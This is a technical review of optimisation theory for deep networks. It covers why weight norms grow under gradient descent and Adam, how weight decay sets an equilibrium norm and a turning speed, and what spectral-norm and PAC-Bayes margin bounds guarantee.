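Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020) argue in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* that gradient descent can limit overfitting even if the weights grow forever, because the growing norm doesn't affect classification. They write each layer's weight matrix as W = ρV, where ρ is its norm and V has norm 1. In a homogeneous network, the predicted class depends only on the V's. Gradient descent on W moves each V at right angles to itself, which keeps its norm at 1. For a given ρ, V stops at the same points as it would under an explicit constraint on its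 norm. They conclude that gradient descent controls complexity in much the same way as a norm penalty whose strength shrinks to zero.

This argument does not fully support its conclusion. A network that has memorised random labels still fits them after normalisation, so the constraint alone does not rule out memorisation. Poggio and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the gap between the normalised network's training and test loss shrank very slowly towards zero as they added data. But as long as a network fits random labels, its test accuracy stays at chance, so the gap in classification error stays large.

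Any useful control of overfitting has to come from the margin that the normalised weights achieve. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that a deep network can settle on many different solutions, that the course of training determines which one it reaches, and that some predict better than others. They leave open what leads to the best ones.

### Squared loss

With squared loss, the norm can converge. If the one-weight model has a target of 1 and the loss ½(w − 1)², gradient flow from zero gives w = 1 − e^(−t), which is within 0.001 of the target by t = 7. With cross-entropy, the weight is about 1.8 at t = 7 and still growing.

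In linear regression, the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. In a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the starting weights eventually become negligible because the weights keep growing. So, at least in linear models, gradient descent's preference among solutions is less robust under squared loss, where the norm stops growing. Poggio and colleagues found no equally robust mechanism for squared loss in deep networks, and they conjecture that networks with more than two layers generally don't converge to minimum-norm solutions under that loss. If they are right, a norm that has converged may still be much larger than fitting the data requires.

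### Large steps and other optimisers

Soudry and colleagues assumed a learning rate small enough for the loss to fall at every step. In practice, learning rates are often so high that the loss goes up and down on its way to zero, a regime known as the edge of stability. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that a linear classifier trained with two-class cross-entropy still behaves in the same way at any constant learning rate η, under mild conditions on the data. The part of the weights at right angles to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, and the part along it is at least

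$$\frac{\log t + \log(\eta\gamma^2/2)}{\gamma}$$

In this bound, a tenfold higher learning rate has the same effect as ten times as many steps.

The form of the loss matters more at high learning rates. The exponential loss is almost identical to cross-entropy when margins are large, and with small steps, training with either loss moves the weights toward the same direction. But Wu and colleagues give an example with two data points in which a learning rate of 4 or more makes the exponential loss diverge to infinity, and the weights jump from one side of the maximum-margin direction to the other at every step. Cross-entropy prevents this because the gradient from each example is bounded, however badly the classifier gets it wrong.

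The choice of optimiser can change the direction in which the weights grow. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that each optimiser they studied is biased towards a large margin relative to its own measure of weight size, assuming that the learning rate falls quickly over time and the direction of the weights converges. This measure is the ordinary weight norm for gradient descent with momentum, the largest single weight for Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon. When they trained small networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, each optimiser did best on the margin predicted for it.

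Weights grow much faster under Adam than under gradient descent when the learning rate is constant or falls slowly. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *Watch Your Step* that −log of the training loss then grows in proportion to the number of steps, t, rather than log t. As long as the normalised margin stays above some positive value, this implies that the weight norm of an L-layer network is of order t^(1/L). With five layers, the norm would roughly quadruple between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, compared with a 15% increase under gradient descent.

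Adam divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so smaller gradients don't necessarily lead to smaller steps. The loss can fall only as fast as the larger past gradients fade from this average. At a common setting, where the average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, the logarithm of the loss falls by about 0.0005 per step. The rates that Gronich and Vardi measured in three-layer ReLU networks closely matched the theory.

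In deep linear networks with more than two layers, Adam with a constant learning rate provably doesn't favour any fixed norm. Large gradients early in training have a lasting effect on Adam's running averages, so the final direction of the weights depends on their initial values.

The proof leaves out a small constant that Adam normally adds to the running average to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are smaller than this constant, Adam starts to act like gradient descent, and norm growth should slow. In the experiments, the constant made little difference for most of training. Logarithmic growth is therefore a poor explanation for a flat norm curve in a network trained with Adam at a fixed learning rate, at least until the gradients are extremely small.

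### Finite training time

Most of these results describe the limit of endless training, and real runs stop. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, derived bounds that hold at every time t for linear classifiers whose inputs have length at most 1. For gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from a very small norm and an average loss of 1, they come to roughly

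$$\log(1 + \gamma^2 t) \;\le\; N(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log(1 + \gamma^2 t)$$

If γ = 0.1, the norm at t = 1,000,000 is between 9 and 921. The long-run formula, (log t)/γ, gives 138. The bounds show that growth is slow from the start, but they differ by a factor of about 100.

In Bao's simulations, the weights turned most of the way towards the maximum-margin direction early on, while the norm kept growing. If this is typical, a run of ordinary length could get much of the benefit of a large margin. His theorem is much weaker evidence of early alignment than the simulations. It guarantees a cosine of about γ between the weights and the maximum-margin direction, or √γ for favourable data. With γ = 0.1, the better figure is 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees. The guaranteed time is also useless in practice at this margin. For weights that start at right angles to the maximum-margin direction,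 the time his formula allows for reaching a cosine of 0.1 has more than 10^86 digits.

### A preferred direction, not a bounded norm

These theorems hold whether or not the labels are correct. If a homogeneous network fits random labels, gradient flow makes its norm grow without limit, its direction converge and its smoothed margin rise, just as with correct labels. The proofs therefore don't support the idea that a network stops overfitting because its weights stop growing. With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, the weights of a network that fits its data keep growing.

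These results do support a preference among the solutions that fit. In a linear classifier, this preference also links norm growth to how hard the labels are to fit, since the norm eventually grows like (log t)/γ, where t is training time and γ is the margin the labels allow. If random labels allow a margin only a tenth as large as true labels do, the norm eventually grows ten times as fast on them. This agrees with the low-norm proposal, in which random labels need larger weights, but only if "larger" means larger for a given margin. A network can reach any norm on either set of labels if it trains for long enough. The normalised margin could distinguish the two sets, and generalisation bounds address whether a large one guarantees a low test error.

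## How weight decay makes norms level off

The theorems about endless norm growth assume training without weight decay. Most large training runs use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. In a normalised layer, this is enough to make the norm level off, and a short calculation gives the plateau value and the time needed to reach it.

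### The balance under SGD

In a scale-invariant layer, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector w. It also shrinks as the weights grow, because a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. Its norm is G/‖w‖, where G is the gradient norm when the weights are rescaled to norm 1.

With weight decay, a step of SGD shortens the weights to (1 − ηλ)w and moves them a distance ηG/‖w‖ at right angles. Pythagoras's theorem gives the new squared norm:

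$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w_t\|^2}$$

Decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² (ignoring a much smaller term in η²λ²), and the gradient adds η²G²/‖w‖². The two cancel when

$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda}$$

The weight norm levels off at an equilibrium, where weight decay removes as much as the gradient adds. Above the equilibrium, decay removes more than the gradient adds, and below it, decay removes less, so the norm returns to it from either side.

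To see how quickly, treat the steps as continuous time. The fourth power of the norm then obeys

$$\frac{d\|w\|^4}{dt} = 2\eta^2G^2 - 4\eta\lambda\|w\|^4$$

Its distance from the equilibrium value shrinks by 63% every 1/(4ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common settings for CIFAR-10, that is every 5,000 steps.

Without weight decay, only the first term remains. The fourth power of the norm then grows at a constant rate, so the norm grows like t^(1/4), or 19% over the second half of a run. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that in a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, the first layer's effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², fell tenfold over 50 epochs because the norm grew. The norm must therefore have roughly tripled. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between cuts in the learning rate.

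### How fast the weights turn

At equilibrium the weights keep moving. Each update turns them by an angle equal to its length divided by the norm:

$$\frac{\eta G}{\|w\|^2} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}\ \text{ radians}$$

*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this the angular update. G cancels out, so the angular update depends only on the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001, it is 0.36 degrees per step. Wan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with these settings, and both the norm and the angular update in the layer they plotted settled at the values the formulas predict.

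The ratio η/λ therefore determines the norm of the weights, and the product ηλ determines how fast they change direction. In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) changed the ratio while keeping the product fixed. They trained VGG16, an image classifier, until it settled, then cut η tenfold and raised λ tenfold. By the formula, this lowers the norm to about a third of its previous level once it settles again. The network nevertheless returned to its earlier behaviour, in a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

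They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, freezing its output layer and the learned scaling factors in its normalisation layers to make the network fully scale-invariant. Five runs used different random schedules for 500 epochs, then the same settings. They converged on the same norm and similar accuracy, and all reached about 95% on the test set after a final cut in the learning rate. In another long run, the norm stayed near 39 while the distance between checkpoints grew to about the same value, which means the angle between their weight vectors was about 60 degrees.

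### The balance under AdamW

Because Adam compensates for the size of the gradients, each weight moves by about η per step. For a layer with C weights, the squared length of an update is about η²C. If updates are unrelated to the current weights, they are perpendicular to them on average, and

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2C, \qquad \text{so at equilibrium} \qquad \frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{C}} = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

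The left side of the last equation is the root-mean-square weight, the typical size of a single weight. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it is about 0.07, and the squared norm approaches equilibrium with a time constant of 1/(2ηλ), or 5,000 steps. Weights that start at a typical size of 0.02 would reach 0.058 after 5,000 steps and 0.069 after 15,000. The norm would therefore grow quickly and then level off, and the calculation predicts this without using any information about the data or what the network has learned.

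In the second of Wen and colleagues' paired runs, η/λ was four times as high as in the first, and the query and key norms were twice as large, as the formula predicts. Both runs had the same ηλ, which fits their nearly identical loss curves.

Without decay, the squared norm grows by η²C at every step, so the norm grows like √t, as T5's did.

### From convergence to a random walk

Van Laarhoven derived the SGD result in 2017, apart from the constants. He began with the L2 penalty, a term added to the loss in proportion to the squared norm, which under SGD amounts to weight decay, and concluded that in a normalised network it only changes the learning speed. His experiments on CIFAR-10 agree. With SGD, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as it should be if the product is what matters. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every update, λ made almost no difference unless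 it was very large. (His paper gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as √(η/λ), but his own formula for the norm implies √(ηλ).)

His derivation assumed that training had converged, but Wan and colleagues point out that weights that turn by a constant angle at every step have not converged. Li and colleagues instead assumed that the gradient noise stays roughly the same size. Wan and colleagues proved that the squared norm approaches equilibrium under ordinary SGD if the average of G² holds steady, and extended the result to momentum. Kosson and colleagues then used their random-walk model to work out the balance for AdamW and several other optimisers.

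If weight decay matters because it sets the turning speed, setting that speed directly should work equally well. Kosson and colleagues held each neuron's weight norm constant and turned its weights so that the average angle per step matched the predicted equilibrium value. A ResNet-20 trained this way reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% for AdamW with decay and 91.1% without it. A GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights ended with a loss of 3.18 under both this method and AdamW with decay, compared with 3.21 without decay.

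A translation model did much worse at first, scoring 20.0 instead of 34.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The decay in the original run had been too weak to bring the model near equilibrium, so the predicted turning speed was far too low. After Kosson and colleagues adjusted the decay coefficient, the score rose to 34.7.

Runs with the same ηλ can still give different results. Biases usually have no weight decay, so how fast they change depends on η alone. When Kosson and colleagues varied η while keeping ηλ fixed, accuracy fell if the biases and scaling factors changed too slowly or too fast.

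### Are the updates really perpendicular?

Many matrices in a transformer don't feed directly into a normalisation layer, so their gradients can have a component along the weights. Kosson and colleagues show that when this component steadily pushes the weights outward, it acts like negative weight decay and cancels part of λ. For this reason, the final layer of their ResNet-50, which isn't scale-invariant, rotated slightly more slowly than predicted. A GPT-2 without extra normalisation also stayed close to the prediction.

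*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* challenges the geometric argument. It tests a vision transformer trained with AdamW, removing the length that the perpendicular part of each update adds to the weights. The weight norm hardly changed, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% without the removal. The paper instead derives the same equilibrium norm by assuming that updates become independent of the weights.

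Momentum makes this experiment weaker evidence than it seems. AdamW's updates average over recent gradients, so each update overlaps with earlier ones, which are already part of the weights. The current update is therefore not perpendicular to the weights, even if every gradient is. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, Kosson and colleagues' formulas imply that the perpendicular part of the current update accounts for only about 5% of the growth. The other 95% comes from the overlap, which the experiment did not remove, so the result is what the geometric argument predicts.

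### Falling learning rates

The norm also takes time to reach a new equilibrium when the learning rate changes. Under SGD, cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the equilibrium norm by a factor of 1.8, but the weights can't shrink faster than weight decay alone would shrink them. After the learning rate drops by a factor of k to η, the norm takes at least log(k)/(4ηλ) steps to reach its new equilibrium, or a tenth as many with momentum 0.9.

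A standard ResNet-50 run lasts 90 epochs, or about 450,000 steps, and cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80. With λ = 0.0001 and a starting rate of 0.1, the formula gives at least 58,000 steps, or 12 epochs, after the first cut. After the second cut, it gives at least 580,000 steps, which is longer than the whole run. Wan and colleagues found that the angular update reached its predicted value within 15 epochs of the first cut but fell short after the later ones. When they also divided the norm by 1.8 at each cut, the angular update matched the prediction throughout.

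The slow fall in the weight norm after a learning-rate cut can look like overfitting. A tenfold cut lowers the effective learning rate tenfold at once, but the effective rate climbs back to about a third of its old value as the weights shrink. In *Weight Rescaling*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with weight decay and found that test accuracy got worse after epoch 60, while the norm was falling. It did not get worse if they switched weight decay off at that point. They call the decline overfitting. Li and colleagues describe the same slow rise in error as the norm falls after learning-rate cuts, but they report that training loss rises too, which points to noisier updates rather than memorisation.

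Late in training, the balance also makes gradients grow. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, rewrites it as a ratio:

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

In a ResNet-50 trained with SGD at a constant learning rate, the normalised layers started with different ratios of gradient norm to weight norm and quickly converged on this one. When the learning rate η falls towards zero, the ratio has to rise. In a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled near the end of training.

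Defazio's remedy is to shrink λ in proportion to η, which keeps η/λ, and therefore the equilibrium norm, constant. In the language model, this removed most of the rise in the gradients, steadied the weight norm and lowered the loss. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method. In July 2026, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* applied the same rule to Muon. Its largest model, with 932 million weights, reached the standard run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, so separate tuning might narrow the gap. In both papers, the better model had larger weights at the end of training.

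### Learning rates across model sizes

The balance also affects how well a learning rate chosen for a small model works in a larger one. The Maximal Update Parameterization (μP) is a set of rules meant to make the best rate carry over. For a hidden matrix in a network m times as wide, it divides Adam's learning rate by m. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in language models with up to a billion weights, the best rate carried over well only if they also multiplied λ by m.

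If the weight decay λ is unchanged, dividing the learning rate η by m makes the weights rotate √m times more slowly at equilibrium. Multiplying λ by m restores the speed. μP prescribes the slowdown on the assumption that, in wider networks, updates align much better with a layer's inputs than the weights do. When measured, this assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept the learning speed equal across widths.

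The two scaling rules also lead to different norms. If a square matrix becomes 16 times as wide, its equilibrium norm rises fourfold when λ stays fixed and doesn't change when λ rises with m. The difference in norm between a small and a large model therefore depends partly on how their developers scaled the weight decay.

### Loss spikes when norms shrink too far

Under SGD the equilibrium norm depends on the gradients, which nearly vanish once a network fits its training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them in every update. It easily reached 100% training accuracy but never kept it for long. When the loss was near zero, weight decay kept shrinking the weights until ordinary steps changed their direction so much that the loss rose sharply.

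Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, calculate where this happens. The sharpness of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes, grows like 1/‖w‖² in a scale-invariant layer. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the sharpness exceeds 2. If the sharpness at norm 1 is ρ, the critical norm is

$$\|w\|_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}$$

In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, stronger decay produced loss spikes only with batch or layer normalisation. The spikes coincided with periods when the first layer's norm was below a version of this threshold. The analysis filtered out brief dips below the threshold that caused no spike, so the match was less close than it looks. A transformer with 187 million weights also had more frequent loss spikes with stronger decay. Switching decay off in its fully connected blocks made the spikes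 rarer and lowered the loss. The transformer runs used decay coefficients of 0.5 and 1, well above the usual 0.1.

Together, the formulas for the equilibrium and critical norms imply that SGD is stable at equilibrium only while

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda} < \frac{2G}{\rho}$$

Memorising the training set drives G towards zero, so the condition eventually fails unless ρ falls as fast. Weight decay can therefore repeatedly push a normalised network away from a perfect fit. The network trained on 1,000 images had enough capacity to fit them perfectly, since it did so repeatedly, but instability kept it from maintaining that fit.

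### Why this plateau doesn't limit capacity

Rescaling a scale-invariant layer leaves its function unchanged, so a network that has memorised random labels still fits them regardless of the norm that weight decay produces. Under AdamW, the equilibrium norm should be about the same for true and random labels, because the formula contains only η, λ and the number of weights. Under SGD, the labels can affect the equilibrium norm through G, but doubling G raises the norm by only 41%.

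The constant turning might limit memorisation in another way. Weight decay shrinks each update's contribution to the weights by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. The network therefore has to keep relearning whatever it retains, which should favour patterns that recur over accidental ones that appear once. But this effect would depend on ηλ, not on the norm, and would fade as the learning rate fell to zero.

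Some parameters escape the rescaling argument because their size does affect the output:

- **The output layer.** No normalisation follows it, so doubling its weights doubles the margins (leaving biases aside). Defazio left it out of his correction for this reason.
- **Embeddings.** In a transformer, skip connections add the output of later layers to the input embedding, so a larger embedding gives the original token more influence.
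- **Normalisation gains.** These are the learned factors by which a normalisation layer multiplies its results. In ReLU networks, the next normalisation layer cancels a uniform change in them, so van Laarhoven concluded that a penalty truly regularises only the gains of the last layer.

For parameters like these, limiting their size can restrict the functions the network can compute. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* shows that if each Muon update has a spectral norm of at most η, constant decay eventually keeps a matrix's spectral norm at or below 1/λ, regardless of the data. A similar limit on the output layer would cap the margins and keep the cross-entropy loss above zero. It still wouldn't stop a classifier from fitting random labels, because scaling down the whole output layer, including its biases, doesn't change the predicted classes.

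## What norm and margin bounds guarantee

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a network's test error, computed from its training data and weights. It holds with high probability over the draw of the training examples, and usually for all networks of one architecture at once, however their weights were chosen. Norm and margin bounds depend on the size of the weights rather than their number, which older theory used. They make the low-norm proposal exact by specifying which norm has to stay small and relative to what.

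### Two-layer networks

Older bounds rest on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. The known estimates for neural networks grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so they guarantee nothing for a network with more weights than training examples. *For valid generalization* (Bartlett, 1996) replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which takes the size of the outputs into account. At scale γ, it is the largest number of inputs on which the networks can produce every pattern of labels with outputs at least γ above or below a fixed reference level for each input.

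His theorem covers n training examples with labels +1 and −1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in the set satisfies

$$\text{test error}(h) < \hat{E}_\gamma(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(d\,\ln\frac{50en}{d}\,\log_2(1250n) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here Ê_γ is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, or gets right with an output smaller than γ in absolute value, and d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16.

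In a two-layer network with sigmoid units, each hidden unit's output stays within a fixed range. If each input has k numbers and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most A, then the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most of order A²k/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of hidden units.

The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units. The proof approximates this sum with a suitably scaled average of s units picked at random, where units with larger output weights are more likely to be picked. If the hidden units' outputs lie between −1 and 1, a lemma by Maurey guarantees that some such pick has a root-mean-square error of at most A/√s. With A = 10, 400 picks are enough for an error of 0.5, so at that precision a network with a million hidden units offers no more variety than one with a thousand.

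The norm in this theorem is a sum of absolute values, which can be far larger than the weight norm. For example, ten thousand weights of 0.01 have an absolute sum of 100 and a weight norm of 1. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, since both are meant to fit the data while keeping the weights small.

However, the guarantee needs a lot of data to be useful. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.75 for 10,000 examples and 0.10 for a million. The guarantee also weakens quickly with depth. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, doubling A multiplies the main part of the term by 8 with two layers and by 32,768 with five.

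### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound for deep networks with any number of classes. For ReLU networks with L weight matrices W₁ to W_L, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all weights and all margins γ > 0 together:

$$\text{test error} \le \hat{E}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma n}\ln h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

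$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\|W_i - M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The other terms are as follows:

- Ê_γ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ. Raising γ shrinks the next term but pushes more examples below the threshold, and the best γ can be chosen after training.
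- ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the inputs. If every input has length B, it equals B√n, so the whole term shrinks like 1/√n.
- The product of the spectral norms ‖W_i‖_σ limits how far the network can pull two inputs apart. With three layers of spectral norm 2, inputs at distance 1 give outputs at most 8 apart.
- The sum over layers is a correction factor. For each unit in a layer, take the length of the difference between its incoming weights and those in a reference matrix M_i, then add up these lengths to get ‖W_i − M_i‖_{2,1}. The reference has to be fixed before training. Zero is a simple choice, and the identity matrix suits networks with skip connections.
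- The largest layer width, h, enters directly only through its logarithm.

The proof counts the networks that give meaningfully different outputs on the training inputs. For fixed limits on the norms, it uses a finite list of networks such that every network within those limits gives nearly the same outputs as one on the list. If the list is short, the set of networks within the limits can match few random labellings, so its Rademacher complexity is low.

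For a single layer, Maurey's lemma again gives the length of the list. An error made in one layer then grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer, and this is where the product comes from. If c_i measures how hard layer i is to approximate, allowing it an error ε_i costs about (c_i/ε_i)² in the logarithm of the list's length. The cheapest way to divide a total error ε is to make each ε_i proportional to c_i^(2/3), so a layer with eight times the c_i gets four times the error. The total cost is then

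$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sum_i c_i^{2/3}\right)^{3}$$

Its square root explains the unusual exponents in the correction factor. A standard integral over all precisions converts the list lengths into a Rademacher complexity, and dividing the outputs by the margin γ puts γ in the denominator.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r is at least proportional to r. Any argument that covers this whole set therefore gives a bound that grows at least in proportion to r. They found no matching lower bound for the correction factor, so that factor may be an artefact of how the upper bound was proved.

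### Growing norms and steady bounds

Multiplying all the weights of a five-layer ReLU network with no bias terms by 1.1 raises the weight norm by 10%. Every margin rises by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, and so does the product of the spectral norms. With reference matrices of zero, the correction factor doesn't change, because its numerators and denominators all rise by the same factor. If 5% of the training examples had margins of at most 2 before, 5% have margins of at most 3.22 now, and R/γ is the same at the new threshold, so the bound is unchanged.

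The bound can level off while the norm goes to infinity. This happens when the weights of a homogeneous network converge in direction, as Ji and Telgarsky proved they do under gradient flow.

A bound that depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms can rise even while the weight norm stays flat. Suppose each layer of a five-layer network scales two directions by a factor of 1, so that its Frobenius norm is 1.41 and the product of the spectral norms is 1. If training concentrates each layer on a single direction with a factor of 1.41, the Frobenius norms stay the same but the product rises to 5.7.

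Bartlett and colleagues tracked these quantities in AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random labels. They used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, without weight decay, batch normalisation or any other regularisation. They divided each training example's margin by R‖X‖/n, so that larger normalised margins mean a smaller bound.

In this experiment, the product of spectral norms grew throughout training, even after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth, so the bound levelled off. The distribution of normalised margins over the training set also converged.

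True and random labels gave similar margins before normalisation, but the margins on random labels were clearly smaller after it. This supports the version of the low-norm proposal that does not depend on the scale of the weights, namely that random labels need larger weights for the same margin. Bartlett and colleagues also report that the product of spectral norms tracked the generalisation gap closely across epochs, while the ordinary weight norm did not. Their plot scales the curves so that the two for random labels meet, so it compares the curves' shapes but not the sizes of the bound and the gap.

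Normalised margins reflect some differences in difficulty between data sets but not others. MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, had normalised margins similar to those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. Still, networks classify new CIFAR-100 images far better than chance, which is impossible with random labels, so the normalised margins did not reflect a large difference between the two cases.

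Weight decay did not visibly improve the normalised margins at any strength tested. The scaling argument may explain why. The network had no normalisation layers, so shrinking its weights shrank its outputs. But if decay mostly scales the layers down together, the margins and the product shrink together, and the normalised margins change little.

### The PAC-Bayes version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound by asking how much random noise the weights can tolerate. PAC-Bayes theory compares two probability distributions over weights: a prior, fixed before training, and a posterior centred on the trained weights. The further apart they are, the weaker the guarantee. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every weight, and the prior is centred at zero, their divergence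 is the squared weight norm N² divided by 2σ². The bound is

$$\text{test error} \le \hat{E}_\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{N^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

The bound applies if the noise has at least a 50% chance of changing every output score by less than γ/4 on all possible inputs. A larger margin γ allows more noise, which gives a smaller bound.

Neyshabur and colleagues then worked out how much noise a ReLU network can take. If the inputs have length at most B and the noise matrices U_i are small enough, the output changes by at most

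$$eB\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_\sigma\right)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|_\sigma}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}$$

A larger product of spectral norms leaves room for less noise. Inserting the largest permitted σ gives a generalisation term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma^2\,\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_\sigma^2 + \ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

This bound depends on each layer's Frobenius norm, ‖W_i‖_F, only through its ratio to the layer's spectral norm, so uniform growth again cancels against the margin. Bartlett and colleagues showed that their theorem implies this one up to logarithmic factors, and Neyshabur and colleagues agree that Bartlett's is stronger. The two bounds match, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if all layers have the same norms and every unit's incoming weight vector has the same length.

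### Why the values are so large

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. Norm bounds for deep networks are usually far above 1. A rough example is a network with ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 random weights, scaled so that each unit's incoming weights have length 1. Each matrix then has a spectral norm of about 2 and a Frobenius norm of about 32. The inputs have length 1, the margin is 10, and the training set contains 50,000 examples.

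The product of the spectral norms is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the correction factor is about 15,800. Without constants and logarithms, both bounds come to

$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 15{,}800}{10 \times \sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 7{,}200$$

Getting this value down to 1 would take about 2.6 trillion examples. With the constants from the PAC-Bayes proof, the value itself is 2.8 million, because the proof allows only noise about 70,000 times smaller than a typical weight.

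In this example, counting weights through the VC dimension gives a bound of about Lh/√n, or 45, which is also vacuous but much smaller than the norm bound. Even if the margin were as large as the product of spectral norms, the norm bound would be 71. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that, in this best case, their bound is smaller than the VC bound only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. In the example, √(h/L) is 10, but the Frobenius norm is 16 times the spectral norm. Trained matrices can satisfy the condition if they stretch a few directions much more than the rest.

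Most of the excess comes from the product over layers. The product describes a network in which the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer stretches most. Typical inputs don't line up this way. A random matrix like those in the example roughly preserves the length of a typical input, and a ReLU then removes about half of the squared length. After ten such layers, the signal is about 1/32 as long as the input, while the product allows it to be 1,024 times as long.

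*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) replaces the worst case with measurements of how the layers interact on the training data. In networks trained on MNIST, with 40 units per layer and varying depth D, most terms in the resulting bound grew like 1.57^D, while the product of spectral norms grew like 2.15^D. Over 28 layers, the product grows about 6,600 times as much.

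In return, their proof needs noise too weak to switch any hidden unit on or off, so the bound depends on the smallest input to any ReLU, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. At moderate depths the new bound was orders of magnitude larger than the old ones, and it became smaller only in the 28-layer networks. Ignoring the half of the hidden units closest to switching would make the bound far smaller, but it would no longer be valid.

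### Distance from initialisation

Part of a network's weight norm comes from its random initialisation, not from training. An untrained network has seen no data, so it cannot have overfitted, and its training and test errors differ only by chance. Yet the Frobenius norm of a random layer grows like the square root of its width h. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, argue that a capacity measure should therefore use the weights' distance from their initial values, not from zero. Centring the prior on the initial weights makes this change in the PAC-Bayes bound and reduces the bound by a factor of about √h. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues allows the same change, because its reference matrices can be set to the initial weights.

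Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the MNIST runs with cross-entropy, they stopped once at least 99% of the examples had a margin of 10 or more. Fixing the margin makes the distances comparable. They found:

- The distance stayed about the same or fell as the networks got wider, apart from a slight rise in some very wide ones.
- It grew with the share of random labels, and more so with larger training sets.
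- With clean labels it grew with the number of examples n, typically between n^0.25 and n^0.4.

The effect of random labels again matches the low-norm proposal's prediction. The distance grows with n, which weakens the guarantee. A bound proportional to the distance divided by √n would still shrink, but at the slower end of the range, ten times as much data would lower it by only 21%. The product of spectral norms may also grow.

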